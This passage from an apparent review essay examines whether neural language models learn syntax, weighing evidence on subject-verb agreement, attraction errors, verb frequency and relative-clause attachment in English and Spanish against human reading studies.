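Larger models scored higher within each family, but having enough text in the language also mattered a great deal. Jumelet and colleagues also tested the Goldfish models, each trained on a single language with at most a gigabyte of text. These models have 125 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than the largest Llama, but they averaged 93.8 per cent over the 70 languages they cover, compared with 92.6 for Llama and 93.2 for Gemma. Further training as a chat assistant lowered agreement scores. Gemma's score fell from 90.2 to 85.8 per cent overall and from 98.6 to 96.0 in English.

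The newest families in that evaluation, such as Gemma 3 and Qwen3, date from 2025. English scores are already 98 or 99 per cent, so it can measure almost no further improvement in the models of 2026. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), which uses MultiBLiMP to check the basic grammar of multilingual models, calls the benchmark "fairly simple" because the small Goldfish models already average 95.8 per cent on European languages. Passing it is now a minimum requirement for a language model and provides very little evidence of how the model passes.

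The factors that still make the choice harder are more informative. Jumelet and colleagues measured how far the log probability of the correct sentence exceeded that of the incorrect one in Llama 3, Gemma 3 and the Goldfish models. Greater distance between subject and verb did not reduce this margin. Intervening nouns that differed from the subject in number reduced it, and those that matched increased it. Linzen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 50-unit LSTM in 2016, where long gaps reduced accuracy only slightly but attractors, intervening nouns that differ from the subject in number, reduced it a lot. If a model applied the agreement rule perfectly, it would make no difference whether the intervening nouns were singular or plural. But these nouns also affect people, so the effect is compatible with a model that has the rule and applies it imperfectly, as speakers do.

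## The case that models follow surface cues instead

Sceptics argue that the networks have learned simpler regularities, such as the number of the nearest noun or the verbs that usually follow a given word. In their view, these regularities give the right answer often enough to look like knowledge of grammar, which explains the high agreement scores, but they also produce the errors that attractors cause.

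The sceptics' main argument is that a high score can be weak evidence of syntax. The noun-only networks got about 95 per cent of Wikipedia sentences right, so a network that scores 99 per cent beats them on only about four sentences in a hundred, and nearly all of its score is uninformative. A test provides evidence about syntax only where phrase structure and surface cues lead to different verbs, and it has to rule out more than one cue. The rule "match the nearest noun" fails on sentences with attractors, but "match the first noun" still gets most of them right.

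The best early evidence for the sceptical view comes from sentences like "The farmer that the parents love swims". The words "that the parents love" form an object relative clause, so called because the noun it modifies, "farmer", is the object of the verb inside it. "Love" has to match "parents", the nearest noun, and "swims" has to match "farmer", the first noun. A network that always matched verbs to the nearest noun, or always to the first, would therefore get one of the verbs wrong.

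### Constructed sentences

Such sentences are rare in ordinary text, so Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, generated their own. They wrote templates with slots for words such as "author", "pilot", "laughs" and "smiles", and a program filled the slots in every possible way, producing about 350,000 minimal pairs. They used separate lists for living and non-living subjects to avoid sentences like "the apple laughs".

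They tested an LSTM of the same design as Gulordava's, trained on the same 90 million words of Wikipedia, and a simpler model based on counts of sequences of up to five words. They also tested a second LSTM, trained both to predict words and to give each word a detailed grammatical label. People recruited online saw both sentences of a pair and chose the more acceptable one. The figures are the percentages of pairs in which the model or person picked the grammatical sentence.

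| Position of the verb | Example (tested verb in capitals) | Word counts | LSTM | LSTM with labels | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to its subject | the author LAUGHS | 79 | 94 | 100 | 96 |
| In a clause after another verb | the bankers knew the officer SMILES | 79 | 99 | 93 | 93 |
| Second verb, several words later | the manager writes in a journal every day and LIKES to watch television shows | 50 | 61 | 81 | 82 |
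| After a prepositional phrase | the farmer near the parents SMILES | 50 | 57 | 69 | 85 |
| After a subject relative clause | the officers that love the skater SMILE | 50 | 56 | 74 | 88 |
| After an object relative clause | the farmer that the parents love SWIMS | 50 | 50 | 57 | 85 |
| The same, without "that" | the farmer the parents love SWIMS | 50 | 52 | 52 | 82 |
| Inside an object relative clause | the farmer that the parents LOVE swims | 50 | 84 | 89 | 78 |
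| The same, without "that" | the farmer the parents LOVE swims | 50 | 71 | 81 | 79 |

The word-count model was at chance on all the harder constructions, so familiar word sequences did not help there. The LSTM had clearly learned more than word sequences, because it beat the word-count model on simple sentences, where many of the subject-verb pairs never occurred in the training text. But it too was at chance on verbs that came after an object relative clause. On verbs inside the clause, where the right noun is next to the verb, it did better than people when the clause began with "that" and worse when "that" was missing.

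Marvin and Linzen also give accuracy for each combination of singular and plural nouns. Converting those figures into how often the singular verb won makes the pattern easier to see. These are for the main verb after an object relative clause with "that":

| Sentence opening | LSTM: singular verb won | People: singular verb won |
|---|---|---|
| the author that the minister likes | 83% | 96% |
| the authors that the minister likes | 82% | 23% |
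| the author that the ministers like | 51% | 90% |
| the authors that the ministers like | 50% | 20% |

On these sentences, making the subject plural had almost no effect on the LSTM's result. Changing "author" to "authors" moved it by one percentage point, while changing the irrelevant noun from "minister" to "ministers" moved it by 32. For people, changing the subject moved the result by at least 70 points and changing the other noun moved it by at most six.

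This result is weakened by the scoring method, which compared the probabilities of whole sentences, including the words after the verb. When Marvin and Linzen looked at the verb alone, the LSTM typically gave the grammatical form the higher probability, even in sentences with object relative clauses. The network may therefore have retained some information about the subject that the whole-sentence score doesn't reflect.

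### More text and larger networks

Van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019), in *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models*, trained 125 LSTMs to test whether larger networks with more training text would do better. They used five network sizes, from 100 to 1,600 units per layer, and five amounts of text, from 2 million to 80 million words, with five different samples of text for each combination. They tested the networks on Marvin and Linzen's constructions, but replaced the verbs with "is", "was", "has" and their plurals, so that both the singular and plural forms appeared in even the smallest training samples.

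Accuracy rose with network size only up to 400 units per layer. Increasing the training text from 2 to 10 million words improved accuracy a lot, going from 20 to 40 million improved it less, and going from 40 to 80 million brought no detectable improvement. Every network trained on at least 10 million words was almost perfect when the verb stood next to its subject, but accuracy levelled off at around 70 per cent for verbs inside object relative clauses without "that".

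The networks also had trouble when no noun came between the subject and the verb. They did worse on "the authors laugh and have books" than on "the authors know many different languages and have books", although "have" is closer to its subject in the first sentence. If the networks followed a rule about phrases, the length of the first verb phrase would make no difference.

To estimate how much text would be enough, van Schijndel and colleagues assumed that every further doubling would remove the same fraction of errors as the step from 20 to 40 million words. If that fraction is r, an error rate of e falls after k doublings to

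e × (1 − r)^k

In an invented example, a network errs on 30 per cent of pairs after training on 80 million words, and each doubling of the data removes a tenth of its remaining errors. It would need between six and seven doublings, or about 7.6 billion words, to reach 15 per cent. For every construction on which the real LSTMs still trailed people, van Schijndel and colleagues estimated that matching human accuracy would take more than 10 billion words. Near-perfect accuracy would take trillions for most of them. The researchers called such amounts impractical.

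They also compared their LSTMs with two early transformers, OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT. The transformers did no better than the LSTMs in seven of ten conditions, despite being trained on at least a billion words. The comparison is rough because the transformer scores came from another researcher's test, which used the original, rarer verbs. BERT had also been trained to use the words after the verb but was tested without them.

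Later transformers proved the pessimistic part of this forecast wrong. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman, Ang and colleagues, 2021) tested the largest version of GPT-2 on Marvin and Linzen's sentences with their original verbs. The model chose correctly in 99 per cent of pairs after object relative clauses, with or without "that", and in 96 per cent after prepositional phrases. Newman and colleagues compared probabilities at the verb alone, which could explain some of the improvement over the LSTM, but hardly all of it. The criticism that networks perform at chance on these sentences therefore applies to the LSTMs of 2018 but not to transformers.

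In other tests, transformers were also highly accurate but not perfect. *Does BERT agree?* (2019) reports that BERT was correct on 94.3 per cent of agreement items in 26 languages, and that its accuracy fell slightly as the distance between the agreeing words grew. Wilson, Zhou and Frank (2023), in *Subject-verb agreement with Seq2Seq transformers*, found that larger models of Google's T5 type did better than smaller ones, though their subtitle includes the qualification "but still not best".

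The 2019 argument now holds only as a point about efficiency. Developers train models on trillions of words, so the amounts that van Schijndel and colleagues thought unrealistic have become ordinary, but a child hears far fewer words. If a network needs billions of words to handle relative clauses, its success is weak evidence that children could learn them without an inborn preference for phrase structure.

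### Tests that simpler models also pass

Success on a test counts as evidence of syntax only once someone has shown that a model without syntax fails it. Kodner and Gupta examined a test for which nobody had shown this. Grusha Prasad and colleagues had based the test on priming, the finding in psychology that people read a sentence more easily just after reading another of the same kind. The researchers trained existing LSTMs a little further on 20 sentences of one type and measured how far surprisal fell on 50 new sentences. The types included object relative clauses ("the cake that the baker baked impressed the customers") and subject relative clauses ("the baker that baked the cake impressed the customers"). Surprisal fell more for new sentences of the same type than for other types, and the researchers concluded that the networks recognised the structures.

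Kodner and Gupta repeated the experiment with a model based on counts of sequences of up to four words, and it showed the same advantage for six of the seven sentence types. They then took the original LSTMs and scrambled the word order of the 20 priming sentences, which destroyed the structure but kept the vocabulary. The advantage again appeared for six of the seven types. They suggest two surface explanations. Object relative clauses often contain the pair "that the", but subject relative clauses of this kind never do. And because every sentence had to make sense, sentences of one type tended to use verbs that behave alike elsewhere in the language.

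The advantage was smaller in both of these experiments than in the original one, so the LSTMs may also have had some syntactic knowledge. Kodner and Gupta reply that the original test counted any significant difference as a success, whatever its size. They add that word order and vocabulary together could explain the larger effect, but they did not test that combination.

Their criticism weakens the agreement results much less. Marvin and Linzen ran a word-count model, and it scored 50 per cent wherever the verb was far from its subject. The dataset's tests of words such as "ever", which need a negative context, are more vulnerable. They use pairs like "no authors that the security guards like have ever been famous" and "the authors that no security guards like have ever been famous". The count model got 60 per cent of these right, because "that the" is more common than "that no". This kind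 of flaw is in the test itself, so it would mislead researchers about a transformer as easily as about an LSTM.

### Particular verbs and their frequency

Marvin and Linzen's LSTM was much more accurate with some verbs than with others. On the simplest sentences, with one noun and one verb, its accuracy was 100 per cent for "is" and "are" and 60 per cent for "swims". A network that applies a rule about subjects and verbs should be equally accurate with any verb.

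Newman and colleagues showed that transformers have a milder form of this problem, which the usual tests conceal by using a handful of common verbs. They compiled a list of 3,562 English verbs and used those whose singular and plural forms were both single items in a model's vocabulary, about 1,000 to 1,250 depending on the model. They then calculated two scores. The first is the percentage of verbs for which the correct form is more probable than the wrong one, with every verb counting equally. The second weights verbs by how likely the model is to use them:

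sum of P(correct form) ÷ sum of [P(correct form) + P(wrong form)]

where both sums run over all the verbs. Suppose that after "the keys to the cabinet" a model favours "are" over "is", but also "exists" over "exist". With only these two verbs, the first score is 50 per cent. If "are" and "exist" together have 70 per cent of the probability, the second score is 70 per cent. A standard test that happened to use only "is" and "are" would give 100. For the largest GPT-2 the three scores were:

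| Position of the verb | Standard test | All verbs equally | Weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to its subject | 100 | 86 | 90 |
| After a prepositional phrase | 96 | 76 | 84 |
| After a subject relative clause | 97 | 77 | 82 |
| After an object relative clause | 99 | 89 | 95 |

The figures in the first row are partly unfair to GPT-2, which is given only the words before the verb. After "the officer", "experience" could be a noun rather than a wrong verb, as in "the officer experience is overwhelming". This ambiguity does not explain the figures in the other rows.

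Scores fell furthest, by up to 40 per cent, on verbs to which a model assigned a low probability in the context. Testing only a short list of verbs can also make a model look worse than it is. In "the senators that the skater ___ are young", BERT gave "like" a higher probability than "likes", which a standard test counts as an error. But the words it ranked highest for the gap were "meets", "encounters" and "sees", all correct. These models therefore mostly get agreement right in text they generate, but are weaker at applying the rule to arbitrary verbs.

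Newman and colleagues measured an association, but Wei and colleagues could show cause and effect because they trained BERT from scratch many times and controlled the training text. In an initial version trained on ordinary Wikipedia text, the error rate on real sentences was 3.3 per cent for subject-verb pairs that had occurred together in training and 8.8 per cent for pairs that had not. On nonsense sentences, the rates were 15.6 and 17.6 per cent. A model that had only memorised pairs would have to guess on new ones and would get half of them wrong, so BERT had learned something general.

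The frequency of the verb forms mattered much more. BERT erred on 2.2 per cent of nonsense sentences when the correct form was at least 16 times as common in the training text as the wrong one, and on 62.5 per cent when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common as the correct one. Some of these imbalances arise because a verb form shares its spelling with another word. For example, "combat" is 102 times as frequent as "combats", largely because it is also a noun.

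To separate the influences, Wei and colleagues chose 60 verbs, removed every sentence containing them from the training text, and put back a fixed number. When they kept singular and plural forms equally common and raised both from one occurrence to 10,000, errors fell steadily. Probes showed that BERT's internal vectors for rare verbs did not reliably encode whether the form was singular or plural, which may explain the errors. BERT seemed to need between 10 and 100 examples to learn the distinction. A model that had learned the agreement rule, but not yet whether a given verb form was singular or plural, would make the same errors.

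A second experiment is harder to reconcile with the view that BERT applies an abstract agreement rule. Wei and colleagues held the frequency of the correct form constant and made the competing form more common. Errors rose, although the probe could recover the number of the correct form as well as before. BERT still encoded the information needed to choose correctly but tended to produce the more common word. Wei and colleagues leave open whether this tendency overrides a rule that BERT has learned or whether BERT lacks the rule. Children make similar errors, using a common form in place of a rarer correct one, and linguists do not usually conclude that the children have no grammar.

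Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, generated 10,000 grammatical but meaningless sentences, such as "the gift in the origins reflects", for each of Marvin and Linzen's constructions. Without an attractor, BERT did almost as well on these as on sensible sentences, but with a single attractor its accuracy fell close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They also replaced one word at a time in real sentences. Replacing the subject lowered accuracy only a little, while replacing the words just before the verb often lowered it a lot, even when those words belonged to a relative clause with no bearing on the verb's number.

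This seems to contradict Wei and colleagues' finding that BERT copes with new subject-verb pairs, but they put each new pair into an otherwise real sentence. Lasri and colleagues replaced everything and always included a noun of the wrong number in constructions that allow one. BERT apparently manages agreement in unfamiliar subject-verb pairs as long as the surrounding words are familiar enough to show where the relative clause or prepositional phrase ends. Of the evidence on transformers in this section, Lasri and colleagues' result comes closest to what sceptics claim, although BERT dates from 2018 and is very small by current standards.

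People also need some help from meaning to get agreement right. In *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences* (2022), Lasri, Seminck and colleagues tested 270 people on similar sentences. The participants also made more errors on nonsense, especially with attractors, and had trouble with largely the same constructions as BERT. Across constructions, differences in human accuracy accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in BERT's accuracy on nonsense sentences and 61 per cent on sensible ones. But attractors in nonsense sentences reduced BERT's accuracy more than people's. People had more trouble than BERT with a verb inside an object relative clause, where the sentence is complicated but the correct noun is right beside the verb.

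### How human and model errors compare

People make attraction errors too, so such an error does not show that a network has not learned the concept of a subject. Psychologists have spent decades working out when people make these errors, so researchers can run a finer test by checking whether networks make them under the same conditions.

People were known to make slightly fewer agreement errors after "the demo tape that promoted the rock singers" than after "the demo tape from the popular rock singers". One explanation is that the clause boundary shields the subject from the noun inside the clause. *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans* (Linzen and Leonard, 2018) confirmed the difference with 384 participants, who read such openings and chose "is" or "are". Linzen and Leonard then tested LSTMs trained to predict the number of the verb. Like people,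 the LSTMs made more errors with a singular subject and a plural intervening noun than the other way round. But they made far more errors with relative clauses than with prepositional phrases, the reverse of the human pattern. Their error rate in the worst condition was 24 or 30 per cent, depending on network size.

A second experiment used openings like "the bird that ate the worms near the trees". People made more agreement errors when "worms" was plural, but making "trees" plural as well had no significant effect. The networks made more errors when both nouns were plural than when only one was. Linzen and Leonard traced these errors to a crude rule of thumb that relative clauses are short. After "the lion that the tigers ate", the next verb should be singular, and the networks got this right more often when the clause was longer, as in "the lion that the extremely hungry tigers ate". But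 they were also more likely to choose a singular verb inside the longer clause, where "tigers" requires a plural, as though the clause had already ended.

This is the clearest case of a network using a surface cue in place of structure, but those LSTMs were trained only to predict number. In *Neural Language Models Capture Some, But Not All, Agreement Attraction Effects*, Arehalli and Linzen (2020) repeated the comparison with five LSTM language models, which were trained to predict words, and the result reversed. Attractors in prepositional phrases caused more errors than those in relative clauses, as they do for people. Arehalli and Linzen suggest that a language model learns more about clauses because it has to predict every word, including the verbs inside them.

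Arehalli and Linzen simulated six human experiments, and the LSTMs reproduced the main finding of three. The most revealing failure involved phrases such as "the threat to the presidents of the company". "Company" is nearest to the verb in the string of words, but "presidents" is nearer in the tree, because "of the company" is part of the phrase that "presidents" heads. People are more affected by the noun nearer in the tree, whereas the LSTMs were more affected by the one nearer in the string, with an estimated effect more than three times as large. This fits the recency bias that Ravfogel and colleagues reported in such networks in 2019. Arehalli and Linzen conclude that the models are sensitive to clause boundaries but lack the finer structure that human readers use.

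The LSTMs also failed on two contrasts that depend on meaning. In one, people are more likely to use a plural verb after "the gang on the motorcycles", which suggests several riders, than after "the gang near the motorcycles". The choice of preposition made no significant difference to the LSTMs.

Research on transformers was at first more favourable. Soo Hyun Ryu and Richard Lewis reported in 2021 that GPT-2 reproduced the human pattern in sentences like "the key to the cabinets are rusty". The plural "cabinets" lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb, just as it makes people read that verb faster. They also linked the effect to attention, arguing that when attention at the verb is divided between the subject and the attractor, the model is in a state like that of a reader who retrieves the wrong noun from memory.

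von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, point out that this and similar studies used only prepositional phrases. They tested eleven transformers, with between 124 million and 4 billion parameters, on sentences from an earlier reading experiment and included object relative clauses. With prepositional phrases, the match to people was good. After a singular subject, a plural attractor lowered the surprisal of the wrong plural verb by an average of 2.4 bits, and all eleven models showed the effect.

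With object relative clauses, none of the eleven models reproduced the human pattern. The tested verb was inside the clause, as in "the marines who the officer want to promote", where "marines" may interfere with agreement between "officer" and the verb. People show interference only when the subject is singular and the verb is wrong. The models showed it in other conditions as well and differed from one another. Ten of the eleven gave the correct verb a higher probability in "the marine who the officers want" than in "the marines who the officers want". A model that matched the verb to any preceding noun would show the opposite, since the singular "marine" should make the plural "want" less likely. So this result fits a simple surface-cue account no better than a human-like one.

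The models in this experiment still favored grammatical verbs. In the sentences with relative clauses, ungrammatical verbs averaged 16.5 bits of surprisal and grammatical ones 11.2, which makes the ungrammatical form roughly 40 times less probable. Von der Malsburg and Padó's conclusion is about how people process sentences, and a model can follow agreement without processing sentences as people do. They also raise the possibility that transformers show attraction effects because the training text contains people's agreement errors. If so, even a close match with people would reveal little about the mechanism. The largest models they tested are small compared with the leading systems of 2026, but the two closest to that generation, Google's Gemma 3 models, departed furthest from the human pattern.

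Comparisons across languages are also mixed. Turk and Neu (2026), in *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction*, studied syncretism, in which one word form serves two grammatical functions. An English noun such as "gardens" has the same form as subject and object, but the possessive "elves'" cannot be a subject. People therefore make more errors after "the statue in the elf's gardens" than after "the statue in the elves' garden". Turk and Neu used a GPT-2-style model for each of four languages to measure how much a plural attractor lowered the surprisal of a wrong plural verb.

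| Language | Attractor (or, in Turkish, head noun) with an ambiguous form | With a distinct form | Effect of ambiguity in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.01 | 0.54 | more errors |
| German | 0.60 | 0.66 | more errors |
| Russian | 0.54 | 0.04 | more errors |
| Turkish | 0.59 | 0.69 | none found |

The English result matches human behavior, but a preference for the nearest noun would produce it too, because "gardens" is next to the verb and "elves'" is not. Turk and Neu count German as a match, but the two German figures are almost the same, whereas people respond differently to the two conditions. The Turkish measurements vary so much that finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists.

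The Russian word "večerinki" can mean "of a party" or "parties". After "room for a party", where it is singular, Russian speakers make more agreement errors than after the true plural, "večerinok", apparently because the singular looks like a plural subject. The Russian model showed no clear sign of this pattern. Turk and Neu suggest that it may have relied more on the rest of the sentence, which shows that the word is singular.

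### Instructions and practice

Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has argued that comparisons of accuracy between people and models are also flawed because people in these experiments receive instructions and practice that the models don't. Earlier researchers had found that models did worse than people on deeply nested clauses. When Lampinen gave large language models a short prompt with some examples, they did better than the people had.

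The same imbalance is present in some of the agreement studies. Lasri, Seminck and colleagues gave their participants brief instructions and three practice items with feedback, while BERT received only a sentence with a gap. Three examples are too few to teach anyone English agreement, but people can learn from them to focus on grammar and ignore the oddness of the sentence. Without a prompt, a language model isn't given that task and instead estimates which word is likely to appear at a given position in text written by people, some of whom make agreement errors. BERT's larger drop on nonsense sentences might therefore be partly due to this difference in task.

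Lampinen's argument applies only to comparisons between models and people. Many of the sceptics' results come from comparing a model with itself under identical conditions, so practice for human participants cannot explain them. BERT made more errors on a verb form when Wei and colleagues had made the competing form more common, and GPT-2 did worse when Newman and colleagues replaced a few common verbs with a thousand others.

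## Why attachment is a harder test than agreement

A network learning English agreement gets constant correction, because nearly every "is", "are", "was" or "were" in its training text has the form its subject requires. If the network expects "is" after "the keys to the cabinet", it is usually wrong about the next word. It gets much less correction on attachment. "The daughter of the colonel who had the accident" is grammatical whichever of the two had the accident, and "had" has the same form either way, so a network could favour either reading without predicting the next word any worse.

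Meaning sometimes shows which noun a relative clause modifies. In *Parsing Ambiguous Relative Clauses in L2 English*, Goad, Guzzo and White contrast "the label of the bottle that was written in Korean", where only the label makes sense, with "the label of the bottle that was filled with orange soda", where only the bottle does. The verb's number can also show which noun is meant. But attachment tests use phrases that neither clue settles, and for those the text contains no answer to learn from. Davis and van Schijndel speculate that this is why agreement is easier to learn from text.

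### Separating syntax from recency

English readers usually attach a relative clause to the nearer noun, as a model with a recency bias would. A test can distinguish syntactic knowledge from recency bias by using a sentence in which the grammar rules out the nearer noun. In "everybody ignored the boy that the girls hated that was boring", one of Davis and van Schijndel's examples, "the girls" is inside the first relative clause, so "that was boring" can describe only the boy. A model that follows the phrase structure should give "was" a higher probability than "were", and a model that follows recency should do the reverse.

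Only one verb form is correct here, however, so this is an agreement test with an attractor. It can show whether a model's preference for low attachment respects phrase boundaries, but not which of two legitimate readings the model prefers. The human comparison is also indirect, because Davis and van Schijndel estimated how people would behave from Linzen and Leonard's experiments, in which the verb agreed with the subject of the sentence and not with a noun modified by a second relative clause.

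The other solution is to test a language whose readers prefer the farther noun. Spanish readers do so when attaching relative clauses, so a recency rule should give the wrong answer. A general rule of looking further back would also fail. Gibson, Pearlmutter and colleagues (1996), in *Recency preference in the human sentence processing mechanism*, point out that Spanish readers of "Juan dijo que Bill se murió ayer" (John said Bill died yesterday) strongly prefer to attach "yesterday" to the nearer verb, "died", as English readers do. To match Spanish readers, a model would have to treat relative clauses differently from adverbs.

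Davis and van Schijndel's LSTMs favoured the nearer noun with both methods. How much this counts against the networks depends on how well established the human preferences are.

### What English and Spanish readers prefer

Fernando Cuetos and Don Mitchell first reported the contrast between English and Spanish in 1988. Lyn Frazier had proposed that readers of every language attach new words to the phrase they are currently processing, a principle called late closure, but most of the evidence came from English. Cuetos and Mitchell gave readers questionnaires with sentences such as "the journalist interviewed the daughter of the colonel who had had the accident". British readers preferred the colonel, and Spanish readers preferred the daughter. Cuetos and Mitchell also timed Spanish readers on sentences with an extra phrase that fitted only one of the nouns, and the readers were slower when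 the phrase forced them to choose the nearer noun.

These preferences are matters of degree. According to Goad and colleagues, Cuetos and Mitchell's Spanish readers chose high attachment about 60 per cent of the time, while a 2008 study found 78 per cent. In typical questionnaires, English readers choose low attachment only around 60 per cent of the time. Paola Dussias found a much sharper contrast in 2003, when Spanish monolinguals chose high attachment 74 per cent of the time and English monolinguals 14 per cent. Manuel Carreiras and Charles Clifton measured reading in 1993 and found a preference for high attachment in Spanish but no preference in American English.

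Davis and van Schijndel took their human baseline from Fernández (2003), *Bilingual Sentence Processing*, which used 24 test sentences per language, 12 with a singular verb in the relative clause and 12 with a plural one. The Spanish sentences are translations of the English ones, so differences in subject matter can't explain a difference between the groups. In one task, participants read at speed, pressing a key to bring up each part of the sentence, and in the other they filled in a questionnaire without time pressure.

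In the speeded task, English and Spanish monolinguals both favoured low attachment. The groups differed only in the questionnaire, where the Spanish speakers chose high attachment more often. Fernández concludes that readers of both languages initially prefer low attachment, then shift towards high attachment as influences other than syntax take effect. In a 1999 questionnaire, Fernández had found that native English speakers chose low attachment for 68 per cent of phrases with "of", compared with 30 per cent for Spanish speakers who had learned English late.

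Whether a model passes an attachment test can depend on which human task it is compared with. Surprisal at "was" estimates difficulty at that word, so its closest human counterpart is reading time. A questionnaire records a decision that the reader makes after finishing the sentence. A Spanish model that favours low attachment matches Spanish readers in Fernández's speeded task but not in the questionnaire. The choice of task doesn't fully explain the disagreement, though, because Cuetos and Mitchell's reading times pointed to high attachment.

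In *Relative clause attachment in German, English, Spanish and French* (2015), Barbara Hemforth and colleagues found a preference for low attachment in Spanish even with questionnaires. They varied the length of the clause, comparing "the son of the colonel who died" with "the son of the colonel who tragically died of a stroke". They also made the whole phrase either the subject of the sentence or an object after the verb. In German, English and Spanish, long clauses produced more high attachment than short ones, and object position produced more than subject position. The effect of position was larger in German and Spanish than in English. Low attachment was still more common than high in every condition except German object position. Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues have since varied length and position in tests of large language models, in *Multilingual Relative Clause Attachment Ambiguity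 Resolution in Large Language Models* (2025).

| Study | Task | English readers | Spanish readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuetos and Mitchell, 1988 | questionnaire | low | high, about 60% |
| Cuetos and Mitchell, 1988 | reading times | not tested | high |
| Carreiras and Clifton, 1993 | reading measures | no preference | high |
| Dussias, 2003 | questionnaire | low (14% high) | high, 74% |
| Fernández, 2003 | speeded reading | low | low |
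| Fernández, 2003 | questionnaire | less high attachment than in Spanish | more high attachment than in English |
| Hemforth and colleagues, 2015 | questionnaire | low | low |

The table is stronger evidence that Spanish and English differ than that Spanish readers always prefer the farther noun. It would be safer to test whether a model favours high attachment more in Spanish than in English, and more with long clauses than with short ones.

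Gibson and colleagues complicated the Spanish pattern further by adding a third noun. Twenty-four Spanish speakers read phrases such as "the lamps near the paintings of the house that was damaged" word by word and pressed a key if the phrase became ungrammatical. In each version, the verb matched only one of the three nouns in number. Every version was grammatical, but readers rejected the phrases least often when the verb matched the nearest noun, more often when it matched the farthest, and most often when it matched the middle one.

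Gibson and colleagues infer that Spanish readers also have a preference for the nearest noun. They propose that it competes with a preference for attaching close to the main verb's phrase, and that the second outweighs the first when there are only two nouns. A model that had learned to skip the nearest noun and choose the one before it would pass the usual two-noun test in Spanish, but with three nouns it would choose the one that readers like least. The three-noun version is therefore a better test of structure. However, Gibson's readers belonged to Boston's academic community, where regular exposure to English could have strengthened their preference for the nearest noun.

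### Are the Spanish clauses really relative clauses?

Grillo and Costa (2014), in *A novel argument for the universality of parsing principles*, argue that much of the apparent difference between languages comes from a structure that earlier researchers overlooked. The Spanish sentence "vi al hijo del panadero que corría en el parque" can mean "I saw the son of the baker who was running in the park", where either man could be running. It can also mean "I saw the son of the baker running in the park". Here, the clause beginning with "que" describes an event the speaker saw and doesn't identify which man the speaker means. Linguists call such a clause a pseudo-relative. It looks exactly like a relative clause, but only the son can be running.

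Alonso-Pascua (2020), in *New evidence on the Pseudorelative-First Hypothesis*, says that Spanish allows a pseudo-relative only when the main verb is a verb of perception, such as "see", and the verb in the clause describes an action in progress. "I called the son of the baker who was running" has no pseudo-relative reading because "call" is not a verb of perception. English has no pseudo-relatives and uses an "-ing" form for the same meaning.

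Grillo and Costa propose that, other things being equal, readers prefer a pseudo-relative whenever the grammar allows one, because it is simpler in structure and interpretation. They argue that readers of all languages prefer to attach genuine relative clauses to the nearer noun. Their best evidence comes from an Italian questionnaire that compared verbs like "see", which allow a pseudo-relative, with verbs like "live with", which do not. Ruíz and Macizo (2021), in *Ambiguous Sentence Processing in Translation*, give its rates of high attachment as 78.6 per cent for verbs like "see" and 24.2 per cent for verbs like "live with".

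If Grillo and Costa are right, the usual Spanish test is much weaker evidence. A recency preference would be the normal human preference for genuine relative clauses in Spanish as well as English, so a Spanish model with that preference would not be failing. One of the sentences Davis and van Schijndel took from Fernández begins "André cenó ayer con el sobrino" (Andrew had dinner yesterday with the nephew). "Had dinner" isn't a verb of perception, so on this account readers should attach the clause low. A better test would change only the main verb, from "called" to "saw", and check whether a Spanish model moves towards high attachment.

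Readers do not reliably do this in Spanish. De Pedis, Zawiszewski and Laka (2025), in *The actress was not on the balcony*, ran two reading experiments with sentences such as one about a shopkeeper's grandson smoking outside a hospital. Half of the sentences had a perception verb. Beforehand, 120 other people rated simple sentences such as "the grandson was smoking", so that the researchers could discard items in which one noun suited the action better than the other.

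In the first experiment, with 153 participants after exclusions, the verb in the clause agreed in number with only one of the two nouns. Readers then answered a question about who was smoking. They were right 86 per cent of the time when the verb matched the farther noun and 61 per cent when it matched the nearer one. The type of main verb did not significantly affect their accuracy. They also read the verb faster when it matched the farther noun, but only by 6 milliseconds on average. In the second experiment, 78 participants read sentences in which both nouns were singular. They chose the farther noun more often than chance, again whether or not the main verb was one of perception.

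De Pedis and colleagues also criticise the earlier evidence. In another of Grillo and Costa's Italian questionnaires, high attachment reached only 56.6 per cent where a pseudo-relative was possible, and still reached between 32.8 and 44 per cent where it was not. De Pedis and colleagues take the hypothesis to predict nearly all high attachment in the first case and nearly all low in the second. That seems too strict, since Grillo and Costa describe a preference that holds when other things are equal. Changing the main verb had no detectable effect on which noun Spanish readers chose, which is more damaging because even a weak version of the hypothesis predicts some effect.

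*Spanish is not different* (2021), by Miriam Aguilar and Nino Grillo, however, reports that the possibility of a pseudo-relative significantly affected attachment in two Spanish questionnaires. But according to De Pedis, high attachment reached only 51 and 55.2 per cent in the relevant conditions. Alonso-Pascua repeated the two Italian questionnaires in Spanish and did not find the predicted high attachment. In eye-tracking experiments by Pozniak, Hemforth and colleagues, French readers had more difficulty after a perception verb when the rest of the sentence ruled out a pseudo-relative, which suggests that they had initially assumed one. Pseudo-relatives probably explain part of the high attachment in some languages, but the 2025 experiments show that they can't explain all of it in Spanish.

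### Preferences and knowledge of grammar

Even if people agreed on which attachment they preferred, a model could know the grammar without sharing that preference. Bilingual readers can show the same separation between knowledge and preference. Ruíz and Macizo describe a 2007 study by Dussias and Nuria Sagarra of native Spanish speakers who had learned English later in life. When reading Spanish, those who had lived in the United States for about seven years preferred low attachment, while those who had spent less than a year in an English-speaking country preferred high attachment. Both groups presumably still knew how Spanish relative clauses work and could build either structure, but they chose different ones.

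Written text also lacks some of the information that guides the choice. Janet Fodor proposed that people give a sentence rhythm and intonation even when they read silently, and that a break before the relative clause encourages them to attach it high. Ruíz and Macizo report that Spanish speakers made this break, after the second noun, in 56 per cent of phrases with a short relative clause and 94 per cent of those with a long one. Hemforth and colleagues suggest that this silent phrasing may be why longer clauses attach high more often. A network trained on text receives punctuation and word order but not the spoken breaks, so it could represent both structures correctly without learning to prefer the one that Spanish readers choose.

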